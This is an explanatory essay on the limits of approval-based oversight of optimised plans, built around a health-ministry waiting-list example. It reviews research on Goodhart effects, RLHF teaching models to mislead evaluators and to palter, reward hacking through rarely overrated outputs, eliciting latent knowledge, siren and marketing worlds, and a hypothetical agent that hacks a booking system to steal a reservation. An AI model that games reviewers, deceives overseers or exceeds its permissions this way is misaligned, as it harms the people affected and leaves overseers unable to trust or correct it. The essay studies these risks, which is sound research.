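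Stricter review may eventually achieve nothing if the errors in the reviewer's ratings are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Very large errors then remain a real possibility, and a longer search can keep finding plans that are even more overrated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens if a reviewer accepts only plans rated above some bar and keeps raising it. Suppose a plan's true value and the error in its rating are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back towards the average of all plans. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit.

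El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They conclude that when the tail is long, optimising the measure can even damage the goal.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* mainly studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a very common way to train language models on people's judgements. Developers collect ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. They usually add a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can earn an enormous average reward by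 very rarely producing an output that the reward model vastly overrates. This barely changes its overall behaviour, so the penalty stays small, and the model can be no more useful than before.

Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, had already posed the problem as how far to optimise a flawed measurement. The word "catastrophic" is debatable. One commenter on the essay objected that ending up no better off than without optimising isn't very bad, and that the word should mean an outcome much worse than average.

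Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. This is encouraging for this kind of training, but the tests did not measure the errors ministers make when reading plans. An approval gate that returns only yes or no has a bounded output, but the reviewer's impression behind that answer could still have a heavy tail.

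The assumption that value and error are independent is more doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. In one of their examples, reviewers judge very good and very bad plans perfectly but are unsure about middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. Their errors on middling plans average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Neither value nor error is heavy-tailed, yet almost every plan rated above 6 will be a middling one overrated by chance, because plans that are really that good are much rarer. The top-rated plan will probably be mediocre however many plans the search covers.

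This pattern is plausible for government plans. Officials may easily recognise ridiculous plans and sound plans of a familiar type, but make most of their errors on unfamiliar plans that sound promising.

Measurements on earlier AI systems fit the idea that value and error are related. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* covers both RLHF and a simpler method, in which a system generates n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The simpler method moves a model away from its original behaviour by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. In tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Getting that far by picking the best of n would require an n of around 60,000. Those systems could therefore undergo a lot of selection before it did harm, but the true objective did then fall, which wouldn't happen if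 errors were light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues, discussing a similar decline in a later experiment, suggest that outputs with very high errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

### Attributes that the objective omits

A plan can also be much worse than one picked at random, because improving what reviewers measure takes money and staff away from something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is bound to happen in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by L attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but a constraint limits how much of everything the world can have at once. The system's objective covers only J < L attributes, and the system keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

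The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total utility of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement, since these are easier to measure.

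If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. The system stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who looked only at the total early on would have seen an improvement and might well have approved the rest, although diversity and well-being were already falling.

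A first theorem shows more generally that, if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could do better by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one that counts towards the score.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push utility down to that level or below, provided two conditions hold:

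- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly speaking, if anyone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, in a version of the model where each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes, as people get more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that harm is not guaranteed without compactness.

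The second condition is the relevant one in the waiting-list case. Family doctors can't fail to refer more sick people than there are, so the harm has a limit, but no health minister would accept harm that great. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective or stops the process, and it wouldn't apply if something kept the search from going too far.

An approval gate adds attributes to the objective. If the minister asks about cancer, cost and rural patients, a plan has to do well on those to win her approval. But if she approves whichever plan scores best on the list and her questions together, she has only made J larger. The same reasoning then applies to everything she doesn't ask about. Her ability to refuse protects her only when she can see that something else is getting worse.

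An objective that leaves nothing out can still go wrong if it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay in an intermediate state, useful only as a step towards a goal, or move on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The true reward for the intermediate state is zero. If the designers mistakenly set it at M/20, the agent does best by staying there for ever. Similarly, a minister who gives a proposer a little credit for every month of preparation may receive plans in which the preparation never ends.

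### Honest plans that people should not approve

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that reviewers' approval of an AI system's plans wouldn't be a good enough check even if the system told them the truth about those plans.

Steiner imagines that people give an AI system plenty of feedback, are honestly informed about what its plans will do, and have the final say. The system still has to propose promising plans, or people will spend all their time rejecting bad ones. The obvious way to get promising plans is to train the system on human approval. That normally teaches a system to deceive, so Steiner supposes that somebody has solved that problem. He claims that training will still find plans that people approve for bad reasons, since true statements in the right order can persuade people of far too much. This can happen without the system having any manipulative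 thoughts, because training has already favoured whatever persuades people.

Steiner argues that a plan can be bad even if people understood and approved it, because approval on the day is only one source of evidence about what they value. Other sources include how they behave, what they think after healthy reflection, their community's views and whether they approve later on. These usually agree well enough, but selecting hard for approval on the day can make it diverge from the others.

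Steiner describes two ways for an approved plan to be wrong. One is a direct mistake, like that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas did want gold, but he hadn't thought about food. Steiner thinks people regularly make such mistakes. For instance, they fail to ask about an effect they would immediately recognise as important, or they judge a plan on respectable measures that leave out much of what matters. The referral plan fits both descriptions.

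Reviewers may also approve a plan with a step such as "learn more, then use this procedure to decide what to do next" without seeing where the procedure leads. Steiner compares a system that modifies itself to water running downhill. Many rivers end in the Atlantic, so water that reaches it has lost most of the information about where it began. The system could likewise lose most of the information about its starting point, including the values that people tried to give it.

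One reader disagreed, arguing that a company with a highly intelligent, non-deceptive system would surely begin by asking it which questions people would regret asking, and how to get useful answers while avoiding those. Another commenter replied that "non-deceptive" has to mean not misleading people about anything they consider important, since any statement moves some of the listener's beliefs closer to the truth and others further away. A system that can avoid misleading people in this sense already understands a good deal about human values and uses that understanding to choose its words, so building one means solving most of the problem that honesty was supposed to let people avoid.

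The reader's suggestion is still good, because asking takes almost no effort. It would help most where the system could predict the minister's regret but its objective didn't reward mentioning it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, thinks this is now the main worry. She used to fear that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it had no information that people cared about it. Language models do have that sort of information, she says, but developers have no reliable way to make it the target of the optimisation and train on feedback instead.

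In her example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees a confirmed booking and gives a thumbs up. Asking the model what people would want seemed promising to her, but the models of the time answered inconsistently. When asked about making people falsely believe they were happy, one model's response was no if it had to explain its answer and yes if it didn't.

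Steiner concedes that his target is partly a straw man, since no group of AI safety researchers proposes to solve deception and then simply optimise for approval. He doesn't estimate how often selection would produce a bad plan that people like, but he expects to be among those fooled. He compares a system that has learned to impress its auditors to Armstrong's siren worlds.

### Training on approval, with human judges

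Experiments can test the narrower claim that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

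Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests in a larger set, to imitate their reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

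They then recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output, and correct judgements earned more money. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their work, including more of the work that was wrong:

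| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both times, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain those figures. With the task-specific reward model, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

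The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Training had changed the work itself. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. Its programs also became harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

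Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval, although a similar one had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* gives a reason to expect such difficulty, since deception depends on what happens in the world and isn't intrinsically tied to what a model is thinking.

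### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised serious criticisms of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the question-answering model had seen only a short opening portion of each passage during training. They asked another AI model to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The question-answering model therefore couldn't learn to be correct, and training could teach it little except persuasion.

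Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which used the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward went up. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text. The programming task had similar but milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

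Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long document, and that several popular training frameworks cut texts short. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice, and that other researchers had cited the paper as a natural example of misalignment.

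The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training, because the experiment is poor evidence that RLHF generally teaches models to mislead. But people did approve many more wrong answers after the model was trained, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

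The critique also helps identify when selecting for approval is dangerous. When the reward model had the full passage, being right was a good way to win its approval, and training made the other model more accurate. Without the passage, the model being trained could win approval only by being persuasive. Raters who judge a ten-year health plan by reading it can check some of it, such as the arithmetic, but they can't check most of the consequences, which puts them in a similar position to the reward model without the passage.

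More recent work supports the concern in a weaker form. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8 per cent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 per cent, and unverified claims and paltering by about 4 per cent each. These increases are modest, and they describe what the models wrote, not how many people made a wrong decision because of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related fault, uncritical agreement with the user, and sets out conditions under which people's recorded preferences bias the reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour.

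The increase in paltering bears most directly on Steiner's argument, because paltering means misleading people with true statements. A referral plan could palter by reporting that the list will fall by 24,000 names and that patients already on it will wait less. Officials who checked both statements would find them correct.

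## Can reviewers judge a simulated world from its description?

Suppose the proposer gives the minister a written forecast and a simulation of the country for the five years after the referral plan takes effect. In the simulation, she can walk through a hospital, follow a patient home or read next year's newspapers.

The minister might still give a false approval, for three reasons. The simulation may be wrong. For example, it may assume that family doctors will obey the new rules, when they will actually send patients to emergency departments. The simulation may be right but its description incomplete. For example, the computer may track people who are ill at home while the screens show only hospitals. Or the minister may see everything and misjudge what she values. For example, she might watch a simulated man give up on his referral, think it a sensible saving, and change her mind a year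 later when she meets someone like him.

Officials can test a simulation by comparing its early predictions with events, and better data may improve it. But even if we generously assume that the simulation is accurate, a minister could still look at the wrong screens or misread her own values.

### A hundred scenes

Nobody can watch a whole country for five years, so the minister has to sample. If 1 per cent of the scenes show the plan's flaw and she views 100 scenes picked at random, the chance that she misses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If she views 300, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A proposer can't make the flaw harder to find by moving it to a quiet district, because every scene is equally likely to be picked.

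A proposer can still get a flaw past this check if it affects few people. Suppose the plan keeps 24,000 people off the list in a country of 60 million, or 0.04 per cent of the population, and all of them need hospital care. If the minister follows 100 people at random, there is a 96 per cent chance that she meets none of the 24,000. She would have to follow about 7,500 people to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and about twice as many if half of those affected looked well when she saw them.

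She would do far better if she knew where to look. Suppose she asks to see only patients whose doctors decided not to refer them, and 30 per cent of those patients need hospital care. If she reviews ten cases, she has only a 3 per cent chance of missing the problem. But she has to think of asking for those cases, and she had the same difficulty with the written plan.

These figures all assume that the scenes contain the relevant facts. If the description omits them, no scene will show the flaw, and she will miss it however many she views. Viewing more scenes may even do harm, because a million reassuring scenes will probably make her more confident than a hundred would.

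### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) begins by imagining a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but confined so that it can only answer questions. People ask it to design possible futures, each with a list of steps that would bring it about. If they inspect a future and approve it, the steps take effect exactly as planned. Armstrong supposes that the AI has to do all this honestly, so its only choice is which futures to present.

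Armstrong argues that this is enough freedom to do enormous harm. The reviewers judge a future by what he calls inspection criteria, which include their values, their yardsticks, how they follow up first impressions and any clever schemes for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future, so the AI can look for a future that satisfies them and fill the rest of it with as much misery as possible. He calls the result a siren world.

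He thinks he could fall for one himself. It might look complicated and rather frightening at first, but something about it would make him want to look deeper. As he studied it, he would seem to learn about his own values, and each doubt he raised would end in new confirmation that the AI understood him. In this version, the inspection changes his standard, so he becomes less likely to refuse the longer he looks.

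If the evil AI could design a siren world, that world is one of the possible futures, so a wide enough search for futures that pass inspection will find it even if no one intends harm. Armstrong considers the hopeful reply that being happy is easier than pretending to be. A siren world needs machinery to conceal its misery, so good futures that pass inspection may be far more common than siren worlds.

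Another danger is what Armstrong calls a marketing world, the future that makes the best possible impression on the inspectors. It may be terrible in every other respect, though it needn't contain any hidden evil. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score from an outside observer. One looks after happy people and mostly leaves them alone, while the other controls a population of lifelike puppets. The puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't constantly display their happiness for a possible observer.

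Extra stages of inspection don't remove the problem. If people filter the futures by a summary, then an automated check, then a brief look for themselves, the search will favour futures that pass all three.

In the discussion of the essay, Armstrong gave some invented numbers that show why a harder search makes inspection less informative. Suppose that one future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, that one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, and that a siren or marketing world always ranks top if the search finds one. A random search then gives these results:

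| Futures searched | Acceptable futures expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | Probable winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | A future that nobody wants |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | An acceptable future |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 | A siren or marketing world (63 per cent) |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | 100 | A siren or marketing world (almost certain) |

In every row, acceptable futures are 10²⁰ times as common as deceptive ones, and the inspectors apply the same criteria. A high score almost guarantees an acceptable future after 10¹⁰² attempts, but a deceptive one after 10¹²².

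### Searching less

Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. People could set a standard for an acceptable future and choose at random among those that meet it, which is called satisficing. They could also limit the number of futures they rank. A thousand random futures would be very unlikely to include a siren world, but they would also be unlikely to include a good one, and Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable future found, and Armstrong preferred this to a fixed limit. Based on the figures in the table, the first future to pass would be deceptive about once in 10²⁰ searches.

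His most practical suggestion is to search only among real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce 2²⁵ futures, or about 33.5 million. A set that small probably won't include anything as rare as a marketing world, and some of the futures should be acceptable, because people chose the decisions for their importance. He adds the crucial condition that no decision may switch on an AI that itself optimises for passing inspection. A health minister could use a smaller version. If her officials drew up five possible measures, the system could forecast all 32 combinations, and she could read every one.

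One reader of the essay thought the idea too abstract, because nobody can simulate a universe, and couldn't see how to be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and then approve or refuse it. This is an approval gate, and the simulation would only have to cover what the reviewers planned to look at.

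Another reader argued that Armstrong hadn't shown why the best-looking future should be worse than the rest. It probably isn't the best future, but that doesn't make it worse than average. If appearance and quality are unrelated among the acceptable futures, the best-looking one will on average be as good as one drawn at random. This criticism is fair, because Armstrong also needs to assume a trade-off between looking good and being good. The puppets involve such a trade-off, but its strength will differ from case to case.

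A third objection was that the things people value tend to occur together. An engineer who asks for a fast, efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics. The reader thought that a society with excellent education, freedom and sexual equality would likewise probably have little crime. Armstrong answered that a marketing world is optimised to convince people to choose it, not to give them freedom, so the search would favour removing real liberty whenever that made the world look freer. Both arguments apply to waiting lists. Shorter lists and healthier patients often do occur together, as when a hospital hires more surgeons, but changing the referral form can shorten the list without making patients healthier.

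The most damaging objection for an approval gate is to Armstrong's remedy. One reader argued that an AI with slightly wrong values might produce futures as bad as siren worlds, and that such AIs are likelier than AIs with exactly the right values. Attractive but terrible futures would then be common, and a random choice among acceptable-looking ones wouldn't avoid them. Searching less protects people from rare flaws, but the referral plan's flaw is far more common than one in 10¹²⁰, since tighter referral rules are among the first things a health department would think of. If they were one of the officials' five measures, they would appear in 16 of the 32 combinations.

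A stranger objection was that looking at a predicted world might itself be dangerous. Suppose inspectors view a predicted photograph of a random place on Earth, in a future where a hostile AI has covered the planet with billboards giving persuasive instructions for building that AI. An inspector who is persuaded might build it, even if the decision under review was as trivial as which shoelace to tie first. This would require extraordinarily accurate predictions of the distant future, so the risk is remote for anyone reviewing a health plan.

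Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether he still thought people should avoid optimising, or whether they could instead model everything they know about their own uncertainty and preferences. He largely agreed with the second view, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

### The diamond in the vault

The same difficulty arises without an evil designer or a search through whole universes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that people can't operate it themselves, so they have an AI do it.

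The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but anyone can watch the predicted footage and say whether the diamond looks safe. The developers train another model to imitate those judgements, and the AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage the model rates as safe.

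Suppose the predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. The AI may have found a way to stop the thief, or its plan may let somebody replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one has gone. The prediction is accurate in all three cases, because the camera will show what the predictor forecasts. The people watching can misjudge the plan because the footage doesn't show whether the real diamond is still there.

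Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent cameras, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They would also rather people didn't have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. For the minister, an extra camera would be a second statistic, such as the number of emergency admissions. This would have exposed some of the harm in the referral plan, but if she made it part of her test for approval, the next plan would have to look good on it too.

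Christiano and colleagues therefore want people to be able to ask the predictor what is going on. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, the tampering must be represented somewhere in its calculations. They call this latent knowledge, because it affects the forecast but doesn't appear on the screen. Their problem is how to train an AI to report such knowledge. People could then ask whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and refuse the plan if the answer was no, without having to understand how the theft worked.

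The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers could train it on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened, and hope that it goes on answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for them. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into terms that people use. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of proposals that other people sent in, compares how the two would answer:

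| What the camera shows | What has happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | The diamond has gone | Yes | No |

People's beliefs about the simple cases are correct, so both reporters score perfectly on them. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. Suppose the minister asks whether anyone who needs hospital care will go without it under the referral plan. A human simulator would predict what a minister usually concludes from a shrinking list and tell her no.

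One type of proposal was to reward a reporter for giving varied answers. The direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera, so its answers should vary more. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample, a reporter that earns the reward by randomising its behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues look for a method with no plausible counterexample, so a method that fails their test might still work on most real systems. But even a perfect reporter can only report what the predictor represents. If the predictor had no variable for people who are ill at home, the reporter couldn't warn the minister about them.

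### What training can guarantee

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped within a year to make significant progress towards a solution or get a clear sense of why the problem was hard. There was still no general solution in June 2026, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues had described part of the difficulty mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

They begin by defining honesty. Let Y be the fact that somebody asks about, and let the probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

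Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

Under this definition, an honest AI gives its best guess, which may be wrong. The definition is sensible, but it means a reviewer who asks only a yes-or-no question can miss a serious risk. If the AI thinks a plan has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, its honest answer to "Will this cause a disaster?" is no. The minister would also have to ask for the probability.

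Friedl and colleagues then consider developers who train an AI by marking its answers. They prove that a sufficiently capable AI with enough information to work out the truth will be honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding true answers could therefore produce an honest AI, but it may instead produce one that says what the markers would believe. This can happen if the markers make no mistakes during training but would make them in other situations, and the training method has no preference among AIs that perform equally well. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both AIs would answer all of it correctly.

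Their example is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly, and people then use the AI on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Training doesn't determine whether the AI learns to predict which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct.

A companion theorem covers markers who do make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that an AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible will be dishonest, because it scores higher by copying the pattern. Officials who always overlooked patients missing from a waiting list would be making this kind of mistake.

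The theorem about perfect markers shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. A training method might still favour honest AIs, for example because the direct translator is easier to learn, or because developers base their feedback on what happens inside the system as well as on its answers. Friedl and colleagues mention several methods for predicting what a language model believes, including 2025 work on "activation oracles", which are models trained to explain another model's internal activity. This approach is reasonable, though the detector that Wen and colleagues tried on wrong programs suggests that it can fail.

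Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center had called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's the core difficulty. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at every point in space. Translating between those two descriptions is simple enough, but nobody knows how to do the same for a system whose concepts have no human equivalent, or even what an honest answer from it would be.

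### Proof in place of inspection

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on proof instead of a reviewer's impressions. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that if the world model is right, the AI's behaviour meets the specification. Where the world is uncertain, the proof can put an upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable result.

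In the waiting-list case, the minister would receive equations for illness, referral and treatment. The specification might require a less than 1 per cent chance that more than 100 people who need hospital care go six months without a referral. With a reasonable model of how doctors and patients behave, the verifier could not prove that the referral plan meets this requirement, because the plan would leave thousands of people who need hospital care without a referral for that long.

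A proof has advantages over a tour of the simulation. It covers every future the model allows, including rare ones that a sample of scenes could miss. It also provides the confirmation the minister lacked that every consequence of the plan was acceptable, at least for the consequences in the model. And a siren world's appealing appearance couldn't influence a mechanical proof checker.

The main objection is that the proof only shows the plan is safe in the model, which may differ from the world. If the model assumes that every patient refused a referral goes back to the doctor when their symptoms get worse, a proof that nobody comes to harm can be valid even though many people suffer at home. Optimisation makes this worse, because a system that searches for provably safe plans will tend to find plans whose proofs depend on the model's errors.

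Somebody also has to write the specification. Armstrong argued about this with a reader of his siren worlds essay, whom he challenged to define liberty in code. The reader thought anyone able to build a superintelligent AI could surely do that, if necessary by having the AI simulate a philosophy student and avoid whatever the student thought offended against liberty. Armstrong replied that defining "thinks" and "offend" contained nearly the whole problem. A minister doesn't need to define liberty to protect patients, but the proof won't cover anything she cares about that her specification leaves out.

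The best argument for the proposal is that people can examine the model and the specification before any particular plan depends on them. Doctors could criticise the assumptions about referrals, patients could point out missing harms, and the government could use the corrected version for many later plans. This would use scarce expertise better than asking the minister to notice every problem in each plan, but she would then rely on documents she probably couldn't read herself.

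The British government has funded this approach through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised statement of the programme's aims, says the original version of early 2024 aimed to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the programme's funding at £59 million and described nine research teams working on quantitative safety guarantees. One Oxford team planned to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid, where companies had not adopted a promising kind of AI because it lacked such guarantees. Another planned to check AI systems that run business processes.

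ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the speed of progress in AI. The agency would no longer invest in specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools, and would concentrate on making the tools broader and more powerful. It also cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* page). Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. ARIA now plans to demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity.

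The agency says it still believes in the original vision, and nothing in its explanation suggests that the mathematics failed. But its new focus, cybersecurity, is very different from approving plans for a health service. Much of what a proof has to describe in cybersecurity is software, and engineers can read the code. Nobody has a comparable description of what patients and their doctors will do when a form gets longer.

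## How many flaws do expert reviewers find, and how well do they predict results?

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real plan, so it is hard to know how many a minister misses. Medical journals have instead inserted known errors into papers and counted how many their reviewers report. Other researchers have asked experts to rate proposals, carried the proposals out, and compared the ratings with the results. Railways and roads allow a simpler test, because every finished project has both a forecast cost and an actual one.

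### Errors planted in medical papers

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and her colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a review commented on an average of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Neither hiding who wrote the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reviews affected how many errors they found.

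These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. One reviewer, Trisha Greenhalgh, is now a professor of primary care at Oxford. She wrote years later that she had told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look for more. The editors didn't take up the offer. Her verdict was correct, which matters more for an approval gate than a complete list of faults, so her score of three is a poor measure of her judgement.

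Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recorded both the errors reviewers found and their verdicts on the papers. They sent *BMJ* reviewers three papers over several months. Each described a randomised trial, and the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each. A later analysis of the same experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), covers 607 reviewers. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

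The reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, an unfair way of deciding who gets which treatment. More than 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context. Anyone trained to assess trials learns to check the randomisation, but the flaw in the referral plan is closer to an error of context, because it lies in what happens to people outside the figures.

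Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to condemn a paper, as Greenhalgh did. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had no such reason to stop.

Reviewers were much better at reaching the right verdict than at finding errors. All three papers should have been rejected, and 76 per cent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second. This encouraging result depends on how many major errors the papers contained. If a reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of noticing each major error, and the chances are independent, she has a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one of nine, but only a 29 per cent chance of noticing an error if there is just one. The referral plan has one serious flaw and is otherwise competent, so a minister reading it has far fewer opportunities to become suspicious.

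### What training changed

Between the first and second papers, Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a full day of teaching and others a package to work through at home. On the second paper, the taught group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the home-study group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months after the training, the differences were smaller and, after adjustment for reviewers' initial performance, no longer statistically significant. Four in five participants had expected their reviews to improve.

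One effect did last to the third paper, where 91 per cent of those who had used the package at home recommended rejection, compared with 74 per cent of the untrained group. The training may have made them better judges or only harsher ones. The experiment can't show which, because it included no good papers for reviewers to reject by mistake.

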